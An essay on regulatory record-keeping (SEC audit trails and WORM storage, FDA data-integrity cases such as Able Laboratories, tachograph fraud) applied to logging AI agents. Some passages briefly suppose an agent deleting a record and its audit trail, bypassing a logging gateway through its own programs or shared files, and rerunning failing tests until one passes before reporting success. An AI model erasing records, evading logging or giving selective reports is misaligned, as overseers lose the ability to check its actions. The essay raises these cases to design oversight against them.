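### Write-once storage

In 1997, the SEC allowed broker-dealers to keep these records on electronic media if they used only a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". The industry calls this format WORM, for "write once, read many". Nobody can alter or erase a WORM record before its retention period ends.

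The SEC had optical discs, such as CDs, in mind. A recorder burns permanent marks into the disc, so nobody can edit a file in place. Someone could still destroy a disc or burn a replacement. But firms also had to give each disc a serial number and store a duplicate of every record separately, which would make a missing or substituted disc easier to detect.

The SEC later accepted other technology, as its *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) recounts. In 2003, it allowed systems that combined hardware and software to prevent overwriting, and in 2019 it confirmed that software alone could be enough. The disks in such a system may be physically rewriteable, but the software blocks any command to change or erase a record until its retention date has passed. This is much more convenient than burning discs, but it depends on someone entering the right settings. If a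 clerk enters the wrong retention date, or none, the archive may let somebody delete everything, whereas writing the wrong date on a box of optical discs leaves the data intact.

### The audit-trail alternative

Write-once archives were poorly suited to daily work because they held snapshots, which were harder to search than the constantly updated systems firms used for business. Many firms therefore ran a separate archive only to satisfy the SEC. Examiners, too, usually asked for records from the business system, and wanted the write-once copy only if they suspected that someone had altered a record.

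Several trade associations wanted the SEC to require only "appropriate systems and controls", as the regulator of US futures markets does. The SEC refused because this standard would not commit firms to any specific result that an examiner could test. Its 2022 amendments instead let a firm keep records in its business system, as long as that system can re-create an original that someone has changed or deleted. The system must keep an audit trail with every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action, the identity of the individual responsible "if applicable", and anything else needed to authenticate and restore the original. Firms may still use write-once storage for some or all of their records.

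Suppose a broker sends a client a message, edits it five minutes later and then deletes it:

| Time | What the broker does | Write-once archive | Business system with an audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Writes "I can get you $20 a share" | Stores a locked copy | Stores the message and logs its creation |
| 10:05 | Changes "$20" to "$21" | Stores a second locked copy, if the firm has set it to capture edits | Displays "$21" and logs the old text, the time and the broker's name |
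| 11:00 | Deletes the message | Keeps the copies it has | Stops displaying the message and logs the deletion, the time and the broker's name |

A year later, an examiner could recover the "$20" message under either method. The audit trail would also show the edit, the deletion and who made them. The write-once archive might not contain the "$21" version, because some write-once systems cannot store every version of a record. Firms that use write-once storage must keep a separate log of who entered or changed records, which may supply some of the missing information.

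The archive also has to receive the message in time. If it collected messages only at midnight, this one would already have been gone. The firm would have broken the rule, and its write-once storage could not have prevented that.

The SEC designed the audit trail to give the same protection as write-once storage. It probably does against a broker who edits a message, but its protection may be weaker against someone who controls the whole system. The rule requires the trail to be secure, but doesn't require the firm to keep it on write-once storage. An administrator with access to both could delete a message and its trail, leaving the examiner no record of either. An AI agent with an administrator's permissions could do the same, so its operator should keep the trail on a system where the agent doesn't have those permissions.

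Published hashes, as in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, have a different weakness. Nobody can recover the original text from a hash, so an operator that uses hashes still needs a protected copy of the log.

One detail of the audit-trail rule would suit agents badly. The first draft required the trail to identify the individual behind every change. A compliance company objected that the actor is often an automated process, so the SEC added the words "if applicable". The trail must still include the time of an automated change, but the rule doesn't expressly require it to identify the program. This omission is reasonable for a program that updates account balances every night, but not when a dozen agents work on the same records.

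The SEC also limited the audit trail to finished records. A broker-dealer's list of trades changes throughout the day, but the trail has to cover only the completed daily list. A supervisor checking an AI agent's payments could similarly work from finished records alone, but an accident investigator would need the intermediate steps.

### Who promises to hand over the records

Secure storage is of little use to regulators if they cannot access the records. Before 2022, a broker-dealer with electronic records had to hire an outside company that could open and download them. This company signed a written promise to provide the records to regulators, called an undertaking, and filed it with the broker-dealer's supervisor, usually FINRA. If the broker-dealer ignored a request for its order records, FINRA could ask the outside company to download them instead.

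Since the amendments, a senior executive of the firm can sign the undertaking instead of an outside company. The executive must be able to provide the records, either directly or through a specialist who reports to them. The executive can appoint up to two deputies and three specialists, but remains responsible for fulfilling the undertaking. The SEC first proposed to replace the outside company altogether, but kept it as an option.

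An executive is a much less independent choice. If management has decided to withhold records, the regulator will be asking one of the managers to overrule that decision. The executive has a personal reason to comply, having signed the undertaking. But the SEC also wants the undertaking to work when a firm has collapsed and has too few staff to answer requests, and by then the executive may have left too.

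Companies that store a broker-dealer's records must give the SEC a separate undertaking. Traditionally, they had to promise to let it examine the records and to supply copies. Cloud companies said they could not promise this because they own the servers but their customers control the recordkeeping systems. SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, argues in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025) that cloud storage is more secure because the provider cannot open the records. This objection is sound, because any outsider with permanent access, including a company hired to download records, gives a thief another way in.

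In 2022, the SEC began allowing cloud providers to make a weaker promise. They undertake to "facilitate within [their] ability, and not impede or prevent" access by the SEC, or by a trustee who is winding up a failed firm. They can make this promise only if the broker-dealer can reach its records without their help. If the broker-dealer encrypts the records and holds the only keys, the provider may be able to hand over only unreadable files.

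SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish the storage companies' undertakings. It says that some providers still refuse to sign anything, and that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used the undertakings to get records and has other ways to make firms cooperate. Undertakings can be useful even if they are rarely used, since a firm has less to gain by refusing to hand over records if it knows that the regulator can get them from the storage company. But their rare use leaves little evidence of how well they would work in an emergency.

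### When the storage failed

In December 2016, FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep electronic records in write-once format. The failures affected millions of records at each firm, and hundreds of millions at some. Five Wells Fargo businesses paid $5.5 million between them. Two of them had kept about 350 million records in the wrong format between February 2015 and April 2016, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's 12 Fines of Christmas* (2016).

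FINRA fined Wells Fargo and other firms for leaving records open to alteration, and Fox Business' *FINRA fines Wells Fargo, others $14 million for records' changeable format* notes that FINRA did not say anyone had changed them. Regulators have good reason to punish this without proof of tampering, because a firm that can alter its records without trace can also remove the proof.

In June 2019, staff at JPMorgan's broker-dealer permanently deleted about 47 million emails and instant messages from around 8,700 mailboxes, dating from 1 January to 23 April 2018. They thought the archive would prevent permanent deletion. According to JD Supra, the company that ran the archive had assured JPMorgan in writing that it had coded the messages to be kept for 36 months, but it had not applied the code to one group of email addresses. The messages were 14 to 17 months old, so the firm lost them less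 than halfway through the required period.

JPMorgan did not notice the deletion until October 2019 and reported it to the SEC in January 2020, according to The TRADE. The SEC fined the bank $4 million in June 2023. In twelve investigations, eight of them by the SEC, regulators had asked for records that no longer existed. The effect on those investigations is "unknown – and unknowable", according to the SEC's order, quoted in Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*.

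JPMorgan relied on a written assurance that it could have tested by putting a dummy message in each group of mailboxes and trying to delete it. The deletion would have succeeded in one group and exposed the missing code. An operator can test an agent log the same way. It should repeat the test after every change to the storage settings, and separately for each agent or department, because JPMorgan's archive worked for some mailboxes and not for others.

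### Messages that never reached the archive

The larger scandal involved messages that firms had never stored. In December 2021, JPMorgan's broker-dealer admitted that staff throughout the firm, including senior staff, had discussed business by personal text message, WhatsApp and personal email. The firm agreed to pay $125 million, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021). This was about 31 times its later fine for deleting 47 million messages. The difference makes sense because managers also habitually used personal phones for business, whereas the deletion was a single mistake.

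Many other firms had the same problem, which the industry calls "off-channel" communication. SIFMA counts over 90 SEC cases, with penalties of more than $2.2 billion. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* puts SEC and FINRA penalties since 2022 at over $1.1 billion. Starting in 2022 leaves out JPMorgan's 2021 penalty, but that would explain only a small part of the difference. Both totals are far larger than FINRA's 2016 fines.

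Neither write-once storage nor an audit trail could have helped, because both protect a record only after it enters the system. A secure archive can still contain none of the conversations that matter. An examiner who confirms that nobody has altered the stored messages may even mistake that for evidence that there were no others.

SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda criticised the cases because the SEC had found little wrong apart from the missing records. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the missing messages might have contained evidence of something worse. SIFMA makes a better complaint, that the SEC gave firms no credit for trying in good faith to stop the practice. A firm can ban WhatsApp and train its staff, but it cannot read their personal phones.

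The SEC has since become more sympathetic to the firms. The current rule covers all communications relating to a broker-dealer's "business as such", a phrase that has gone undefined since 1961. In July 2026, the SEC put a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase on its agenda for October, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). A companion proposal would amend the rule for investment advisers. The SEC labels both as deregulatory, so Sidley expects it to narrow what firms must keep.

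SIFMA wants the record-keeping duty to cover mainly messages to customers about securities business. It also wants any firm with reasonable policies to be protected from liability for messages it misses. It would exclude trivial messages such as "I am running late", which seems sensible. It would also exclude emojis, although a thumbs-up in reply to "Shall I sell?" could be the only record of a client's approval.

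In the letter, SIFMA also asks the SEC to exempt "any inputs into and outputs from" AI tools, arguing that these are neither communications between people nor messages to customers. That is true when an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a report, but not when an agent writes to customers. If two firms' agents negotiated a trade with each other, their conversation would fall into neither category. Regulators would still have the order records, but might have no right to see how the agents arrived at the order.

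### Applying this to an agent log

An agent's operator has to decide who could produce the log if the operator refused to or went out of business. Naming an executive to do this is easy and probably enough for an agent that books meetings. If an agent can make payments or change other people's records, someone outside the operator's organization should be able to produce its log, because the operator could benefit from losing it.

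That outsider needs its own copy and a way to decrypt it. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the operator holds the keys, so an outside custodian, like a cloud company storing encrypted files, would be unable to read what it held. The custodian should also practise retrieving entries without the operator's help. It could try this with a random selection a few times a year to check whether its promise was realistic.

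The model's supplier may already have a copy of the agent's inputs and outputs, but it is a poor custodian because it may delete them within weeks or have agreed not to store them. It would also be a party to the dispute if the model caused the accident.

Unrecorded channels are easier to close for an agent than for a broker. The operator can keep the agent's passwords and payment details in a gateway, a program that logs each tool call before passing it on. An agent that tries another route will not have the password. But the gateway records only what the agent asked a tool to do. If the agent runs a program it has written, or leaves instructions for another agent in a shared file, the log may contain one harmless-looking entry and nothing about what followed. The operator should log those activities too, or block them. The operator can also compare the log with outside records, such as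 bank statements, which would show a payment that bypassed the gateway.

A gateway doesn't capture the work employees do through personal AI accounts. This is the closest equivalent to a broker using WhatsApp. SIFMA argues that firms have to use the channels their customers prefer, and employees also have preferences about which agent they use. If the approved agent is much slower or more restricted than the one on their phones, many will use their phones instead, and the company's log will cover less and less of the work.

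## Showing that a record is reliable: rules for medicines and clinical trials

Secure storage preserves whatever a company puts into it, including false results. This worries medicines regulators because they cannot test every batch of tablets and must rely on the manufacturer's records of its own tests. They have therefore written detailed rules on how companies create, correct and review records. In one of the worst cases of falsification, the company's computers had kept the failed tests, but its quality department had not checked them.

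### What Part 11 requires

In 1997, the FDA issued 21 CFR Part 11, which sets out when it will trust electronic records as much as paper ones. eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) gives the current text. The rule applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as a factory's test results or the data from a clinical trial.

Suppose a nurse in a drug trial enters a patient's blood pressure as 180, then corrects it to 130 an hour later. Part 11 makes four main demands of the trial's database:

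- The company must validate the system, which means testing that it works accurately and consistently for its intended use and that it can detect invalid or altered records.
- Only authorised people may use it.
- The software must keep a secure audit trail with the date and time of each entry. The correction must not hide the original 180, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.
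- If a doctor signs the record electronically, the signature must include the doctor's name, the time and its meaning, such as "review" or "approval". The system must tie it to the record so that nobody can move it to another one.

Each signature belongs to one person, and nobody else may reuse it. Companies also need written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign. These rules are meant to stop signers from disowning a record later. Holding an agent responsible in this way would achieve nothing, so a person should sign any important approval in an agent log.

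### Why the FDA stopped enforcing part of the rule

The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) announced that the agency did not intend to enforce Part 11's requirements for validation, audit trails, record retention and copying. Critics had complained that some interpretations of the rule restricted useful technology, cost much more than expected, and discouraged innovation without much benefit to public health. The FDA also narrowed the rule's scope. If a company prints its records and relies on the paper copies, Part 11 generally does not apply.

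The agency kept enforcing the requirements for access and signatures, as well as the record-keeping duties in its other regulations. It advised companies to use a risk assessment to decide which systems needed validation and an audit trail. For example, a word processor that staff use only to write procedures would not need validation. An audit trail is more useful where staff routinely create, change or delete regulated records.

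The FDA intended this policy to be temporary while it revised the rule. But 23 years later it still lists the guidance as final, and the rule still contains the audit-trail requirement. The complaint about cost was reasonable, but the result is a legal duty that the regulator has said it will not enforce. Anyone writing rules for agent logs could avoid this by basing the requirements on what each agent does from the start, with a full audit trail for agents that change important records and much less for agents that draft emails.

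### ALCOA, for a chemist and for an agent

The FDA's later guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), describes reliable data with the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, a draft European guideline, defines ALCOA+ and treats these additions as implicit in the original five. PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an international network of medicines inspectorates.

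The table applies each principle to two records. In the first, a chemist measures the amount of drug in a tablet and gets 98.5% of the amount on the label. In the second, an agent calls a payment tool to send a supplier $4,200.

| Principle | The chemist's result | The agent's payment | How hard for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The chemist's own login and the instrument's identifier | The agent's code and configuration, and the person who approved the payment | Hard if agents share accounts |
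| Legible | A readable number with its unit | A readable request and reply, with the currency | Easy |
| Contemporaneous | Saved as soon as the instrument finishes | Saved before the call and again when the reply arrives | Easy |
| Original | The instrument's full data file, or a true copy | The exact request and reply | Easy |
| Accurate | A calibrated instrument and the correct sample weight | An amount and status that match what the bank did | Hard |
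| Complete | Every test, including failed and abandoned ones | Every attempt, including errors and retries | Hard |
| Consistent | Dates and entries that agree with one another | Times that agree with the bank's | Fairly hard |
| Enduring | Readable until the retention period ends | The same | Fairly easy |
| Available | Easy for an inspector to find and search | Easy for an auditor to find and search | Fairly easy |

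Software has an advantage in recording events as they happen, because it can save each step without relying on anyone's habits. The FDA forbids chemists to write results on scrap paper and copy them into a notebook later, and it expects laboratory instruments to save their data after each step.

Keeping the original is also easy, but designers may keep a summary instead to save space. The FDA does not accept a printout in place of the data file from some instruments, partly because the printed section may not show contaminants. An agent's summary of a web page could similarly leave out the sentence that misled the agent.

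If five chemists share one account, an inspector cannot tell which of them deleted a result. The draft Annex 11 treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. This is another reason to give an agent its own account.

Accuracy is harder because it depends on more than the recorder. A payment tool may return "success" when it has only queued the payment. The log would then copy a misleading response exactly, and only a comparison with the bank's records would reveal the mistake.

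A complete record has to include the results people would rather leave out. The laboratories in the best-known cases failed to include them.

### Testing until something passes

Able Laboratories made generic drugs in Cranbury, New Jersey. FDA inspectors visited between May and July 2005 and reported their findings to the company (FDA, 2005). When a sample failed a test, staff routinely retested it or reprocessed the data, then reported only the passing result. They cut and pasted charts, swapped vials and changed sample weights.

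One tablet of atenolol, a heart drug, released 30.9% of its dose in a test that required at least 85%, but Able reported 102.8%. One sample of a powder for painkiller tablets contained 238.5% of the intended amount of propoxyphene, but Able reported 103.2%.

Able also used selected results to get rid of a test. In March 2004, it asked the FDA for permission to stop checking how evenly it had blended this painkiller's ingredients, but left out the initial failures from 12 batches. The FDA agreed that September, so the false record removed a check that could have exposed the problem.

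The inspectors found the unreported failures in the laboratory's electronic data files. Able's quality department had not reviewed these files or the audit trails before releasing batches. The company recalled all 3,184 batches of its drugs and withdrew at least five applications for approval.

Able's written procedures required chemists to report failures to a supervisor promptly. In a criminal case against one employee, the Department of Justice alleged a conspiracy that lasted from about 1999 to May 2005. A court sentenced the former vice president of quality control to 18 months in jail, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

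Repeated testing works because measurements vary. If a bad batch has a probability *p* of passing one test, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing at least one of *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, this is about 89%. An agent can do the same thing without intending to deceive. A coding agent may rerun an unreliable software test until it passes, then report that the code passed. The report is true, but a reader also needs to know that nine earlier runs failed.

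The FDA requires companies to keep failed results even when they have a sound scientific reason to reject them. The batch record must include the original result and the investigation that justified rejecting it. The agency also objects to laboratories running a real sample as a supposed equipment check to see whether it will pass the official test. Similarly, an operator could run an AI agent in a test environment until it gave a convenient answer and log only the final run. If test runs can influence a real decision, the log should cover them too.

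The Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy falsified test dates. Its US subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013, and the company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Business Standard reports that the subsidiary acknowledged incomplete testing records at one factory and false dates given to the FDA for stability tests at another. These tests check whether a drug keeps its quality over time, and staff had run some of them weeks or months after the reported dates. An automatic timestamp can expose a false date, but only if someone compares the two.

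Eban (2013) reports in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* that a court unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit against Ranbaxy on the day the company pleaded guilty. Employees may know about falsified records that no inspector has seen, and the FDA's 2018 guidance does not let companies handle such tips informally. Staff who work with an agent should likewise have a formal way to report that its log is wrong.

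Similar problems have continued. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists practices that the FDA has described in warning letters since 2014. Companies had disabled audit trails, tested samples "unofficially" and discarded results. Some batch records carried the signatures of people who had not done the review.

### Reviewing the trail

The FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to looking at the crossings-out on a paper record. Companies should review the trail as often as they review the data, so they do some reviews after each significant production step and others before releasing the batch. The FDA also recommends that the people who can alter files and settings be independent of those responsible for the records' contents.

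FDA Law Blog's *New Data Integrity Guidance Imposes Significant Burdens* (2018) objects that none of the regulations the FDA cites mention audit-trail review, and calls this "regulation by guidance". This is fair about the wording, particularly as the FDA had stopped enforcing Part 11's own audit-trail requirement. But the regulations do require complete data from all tests and a review of laboratory records for completeness, which a reviewer who sees only the final result cannot do.

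European regulators want to make the duty explicit. In July 2025 they published a draft revision of Annex 11, the EU guideline on computer systems in medicine manufacturing. The 2011 version, which applies until the European Commission adopts a replacement, leaves more to each company's judgement, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* (2025). Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025) notes that the guideline's principles can also apply outside manufacturing, and discusses clinical trials.

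Under the PIC/S draft, the audit trail must show who made a change, when, and the old and new values. The software must also prompt the user for a reason. The trail must stay on and locked, and no user may edit it. If the trail can be switched off, only an administrator with no part in production may do so, and the software must log each time this happens.

Under the draft, the reviewer must not have been directly involved in the work, and should normally finish before the company releases the batch. Because reading every entry may not be effective, the reviewer should focus on the riskiest processes and look for repeated work, omissions and poorly justified changes.

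The draft requires the audit trail to log "all manual user interactions", which leaves an obvious gap for agents, because an agent that changes a record through another program is not a manual user. The required reason for each change would also be less informative, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any change. Logging the instruction or approval that allowed the agent to make the change would be more useful.

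### Which AI models may make critical decisions

The European regulators published a second draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, at the same time. It covers AI in critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these tasks, it would allow only static models, which do not learn during use, and only if they always give the same output for the same input. It says that companies should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks, but could use them for less important work if a qualified person took responsibility for checking the output.

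This would keep most current AI agents away from decisions such as whether to release a batch. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, an inspector can check the logged output by running the model again on the logged input. A language model may answer differently the second time, so the log may be the only evidence of its first answer.

The draft also requires companies to record which data they used to test a model, when, and how many times. This would help reveal whether a company had kept testing its model on the same data until the model passed.

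Annex 22, including the ban, is still a draft and drew about 1,300 comments in consultation, according to the consultant Sachin Bhandari's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 4 November 2026). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final document by the end of the year. Scilife, a software company, says the target is only to give the European Commission a final text by then, so the annex could take effect later.

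The ban on generative AI in critical tasks may not last. Many commenters wanted regulators to judge language models by the risk of each use, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a summer 2026 workshop on whether safeguards could make such uses acceptable. The agency asked experts whether some decisions should remain off limits to generative AI regardless of safeguards, and how manufacturers could keep independent audits possible when a supplier runs the model in the cloud.

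### Who validates the recorder and who reads the log

A supplier can test that its recorder stores what it receives, but only the operator can test whether the recorder captures everything the operator's agents do. The FDA makes a similar distinction for factory software, where testing the platform does not show that the production instructions a company has created on it contain the right calculations. The draft Annex 11 lets a company use its supplier's test documents, but the company remains fully responsible.

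The operator should therefore give the agent test tasks for which the operator knows what actions to expect, including failed calls, timeouts and a forced shutdown. The operator can then compare the log with the records of the systems the agent used. If none of *n* independent test actions is missing from the log, the operator can be about 95% confident that the rate of missing entries is below 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 actions. This figure applies only to the kinds of action tested, and the operator has to repeat the test after any significant change to the agent, its tools or the recorder.

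The team that runs an agent will understand its log best, but it also has the most reason to overlook repeated failures. A colleague outside the team should review the log regularly, as in the draft Annex 11, and before the agent takes any important, irreversible step. For agents that could cause serious harm, an outside auditor should sometimes repeat the review.

Somebody should look for patterns across an AI's actions every few months, even if there have been no complaints, because checking actions one at a time can miss them. Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Reviewers who compared several months of ratings noticed that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk. The client had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this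 site did packaging, and the tool gave low scores when it could not find words such as "sterile".

The reviewer also has to start with the raw records and work towards the report. At Able, someone who started with a reported pass could often have found data that seemed to support it. To find the failures, they would have had to start with the raw files and trace what happened to each result. An agent's reviewer should likewise choose some attempts from the full log, including failed ones, and check whether the agent's report accounts for them.

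## Guarding against tampering by the people recorded: tachographs

Starting with the raw records helps a reviewer only if nobody has tampered with the device that made them. The tachograph, which records lorry drivers' hours, is especially vulnerable because the driver sits beside it all day and both driver and employer can earn more if it records fewer hours than the driver worked. Cheating has continued through three generations of the device. Inspectors have often caught it by comparing the record with something the driver could not change, such as the distance between two towns.

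### The "spy in the cab"

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 1463/70* (1970) introduced tachographs across what is now the EU. According to Hansard (1979), the British Parliament's record of debates, the regulation covered most goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, as well as buses and coaches that did not run regular services. Britain accepted the regulation when it joined the Communities in 1973 but did not implement it. The trade magazine *Commercial Motor* explained that vehicle owners did not want to pay for the equipment and drivers did not want it to monitor their working day. Opponents called the tachograph "the spy in the cab", a complaint that pilots had also made about cockpit microphones.

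The European Commission took Britain to court, and the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain on 7 February 1979 in Case 128/78, *Commission v United Kingdom* (1979). A leader of the United Road Transport Union warned that any order to fit tachographs would lead to an all-out strike, Commercial Motor reported. A month after the ruling, a minister told the House of Lords that the government had "reluctantly concluded" that it must accept the judgment, according to Hansard. A new government then consulted both sides of the industry. *The Passenger and Goods Vehicles (Recording Equipment) Regulations 1979* (1979) took effect on 14 January 1980, nearly ten years after the European requirement.

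### How people cheated with paper charts

The first tachographs recorded the vehicle's speed and distance, and the driver's type of work, on a waxed paper disc. The driver wrote their name, the date, the starting place and the odometer reading in the middle of the disc. Employers had to keep each disc for a year.

In 1998, the British transport department paid for a study of the system's security by Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* uses an official survey of 1,060 convictions for tachograph offences. The table adds together his figures for mechanical and electronic devices.

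| Type of offence | Drivers (854 convictions) | Haulage companies (206 convictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the procedures without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interfering with the device's power or motion signal | 25% | 21% |
| Tampering with the device itself | 5% | 7% |
| Using radio-controlled and similar gadgets | Under 1% | Under 1% |

In more than two-thirds of the cases, nobody had tampered with the tachograph. Anderson describes a common trick called ghosting, which makes it look as if a company employs more drivers than it does. For example, two drivers would set out from Dundee and Southampton, which are about 800 km apart, too far for one person to drive every day. They would meet halfway, swap lorries and insert new charts. Each drove home the same day, but told inspectors that the two charts covered two days with a night's rest in between. A better seal or sensor would not have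 prevented this, because both tachographs were working properly.

Convictions are a poor measure of how common each offence was, because inspectors catch the offences that are easiest to detect. Only six convictions involved radio-controlled gadgets, which let a driver in the cab falsify the motion signal and restore it before an inspection, but police intelligence suggested their use was becoming widespread. A false record can be worse than no record if a court trusts it. Officers who stopped a speeding lorry but could not find the gadget had trouble getting a conviction, because the sealed and apparently accurate tachograph contradicted their radar.

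Well-informed people in Britain told Anderson that perhaps 5–10% of drivers were persistent offenders and about half offended occasionally. The persistent offenders tended to work for particular companies, and close inspection found signs of past tampering on 20–40% of those companies' vehicles. One company with more than a dozen tachograph convictions operated over 500 lorries. Designers therefore have to plan for tampering by employers with money and technical help, as well as by tired drivers who want to get home.

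Inspectors usually detected even physical tampering by comparing records. If a chart showed 600 km for a drive from Dundee to Southampton, something had interrupted the signal, because the shortest route is longer than that. Inspectors also compared charts with ferry tickets, delivery notes and pay records.

### Anderson's forecast for digital units

The EU planned to replace paper with a digital unit in the vehicle and a smartcard for each driver. Many people expected this to reduce fraud, but Anderson thought the 1998 design might cause "a large-scale breakdown in control".

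One of his reasons was that the new device would store less of the data that inspectors used for comparison. Under a microscope, a paper chart showed the vehicle's speed second by second. The digital unit would keep driving hours for a year, but speed for only 24 hours unless someone downloaded it. It would also record the region where a journey began or ended but not the town, so the inspector looking at the 600 km journey would no longer know that the lorry had gone from Dundee to Southampton.

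He also expected criminals to forge cards in bulk. The cards appeared to share secret keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one card could make others. Drivers could destroy a card to get rid of an awkward record, and the rules would let them drive for 15 days without one. Companies could continue ghosting by pairing an old lorry with a new one. The earlier change from mechanical to electronic tachographs supported his pessimism, since it had led to a tenfold rise in convictions for interfering with the supply to the device.

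Digital tachographs became compulsory in vehicles registered after 1 May 2006, according to the European Commission (2011). The early signs were better than Anderson had feared. Anderson (2007) noted in *Does Bob Go to Jail?* that European criminal courts had been receiving digitally signed tachograph records since late 2006. Commercial Motor reported in 2008 that the Freight Transport Association, a British trade body, had answered 30,000 queries the previous year and knew of no pending case about a falsified digital record. This is weak evidence, because few companies would ask their trade association for advice about cheating. The new units were also still spreading, since some companies had bought lorries with paper tachographs just before the deadline.

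By 2011, the official view was closer to Anderson's. The European Commission described the system as still vulnerable to fraud and listed four problems that he had also identified: unreliable seals, weaknesses in the encryption, misused driver cards, and fraudulent or negligent workshops. But the Commission also found that digital units had greatly reduced paperwork, and it set out to repair the system instead of abandoning it. Anderson's forecast was therefore right about the weak points and too gloomy about their effect. A survey of convictions and a list of weaknesses cannot show whether total cheating rose or fell.

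### Adding a second source of motion

A tachograph normally measures movement through a sensor in the gearbox. A driver or company can attack this signal, borrow another driver's card, or bribe the workshop that calibrates the device. Each attack has its own countermeasures:

| Weak point | Countermeasure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Motion signal | A sensor paired with one recorder and sending it encrypted data, plus a second source of motion | Someone may falsify both sources |
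| Driver card | A personal card that officers can compare with the person at the wheel | Officers stop few vehicles |
| Calibration workshop | Official approval, audits and a workshop card that identifies who made each change | A corrupt technician has genuine equipment |

Encryption depends on honest workshops because a technician pairs the sensor with the recorder. Anderson asked how anyone could load the keys safely "when the fitters are in the pay of the attacker". In 2011, the Commission proposed regular and unannounced audits of workshops and rules against conflicts of interest, according to Commercial Motor's *Beating the fraudsters*. A representative of the Freight Transport Association worried that companies would lose the right to recalibrate their own vehicles. He was more positive about a plan to merge the driver card with the driving licence, which drivers would presumably be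 less willing to lend.

The second source of motion data is a more important improvement because it helps even if the first isn't secure. If the gearbox sensor shows the lorry parked while satellite positions show it crossing France, the recorder can store the conflict as an event. To avoid this, anyone cheating has to falsify both signals so that they agree.

Smart tachographs, compulsory in new vehicles since June 2019, record satellite positions during the working day. This restores some of the journey data Anderson had feared losing. They also have a short-range radio, which lets officers check a passing lorry for signs of tampering, such as a sensor fault or a missing card. EU law does not allow automatic fines based on this radio data, so officers use it to decide which vehicles to stop.

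A second version of the smart tachograph, required in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings. Existing vehicles that work outside the country where they are registered had to switch to it by the end of 2024 if they had paper or older digital units, and by August 2025 if they had the first smart version. In July 2026, the EU extended the requirement to vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders commercially. Vans below 3.5 tonnes had previously been exempt, which gave companies a reason to use them for long trips.

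### American drivers go to court

The US equivalent is the electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to a truck's engine and records driving time automatically. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, issued a rule on such recorders in April 2010. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their trucks, sued, arguing that the agency had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers, for instance by pressing a tired driver to use every remaining minute of legal driving time. A federal appeals court agreed and threw out the rule in August 2011, according to FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2014).

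FMCSA's second attempt, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), covered harassment complaints, drivers' access to their own records and a mute function to keep messages from waking resting drivers. OOIDA sued again, also arguing that constant recording was an unreasonable search, and the same court rejected the challenge in 2016. The first lawsuit delayed the rule by years but led to protections that the agency had originally left out. Many drivers still feel that the devices spy on them, according to The Truth About Cars' *Truckers Suggest Electronic Data Logging Hasn't Made for Safer Roads*.

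### What happened after the mandate

The rule took effect in December 2017, and strict enforcement began the following April. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied its effects using millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small companies and owner-drivers with large companies, most of which already had electronic logs and so had much less to change. This comparison would remove the effect of anything else, such as bad weather, that affected all trucks equally.

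Drivers obeyed the limits on their hours much more often. The worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to the researchers' summary in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. But FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* reports that crashes among small companies and owner-drivers did not fall, and that their unsafe driving offences, including speeding, rose relative to those of large companies.

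Scott and his co-authors explain this with an idea from criminology called offence displacement, in which people prevented from committing one offence commit another. Many truckers earn more by covering more miles, and if they can no longer drive extra hours, they can drive faster. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that drivers were "rushing more to get the loads done in that hard window".

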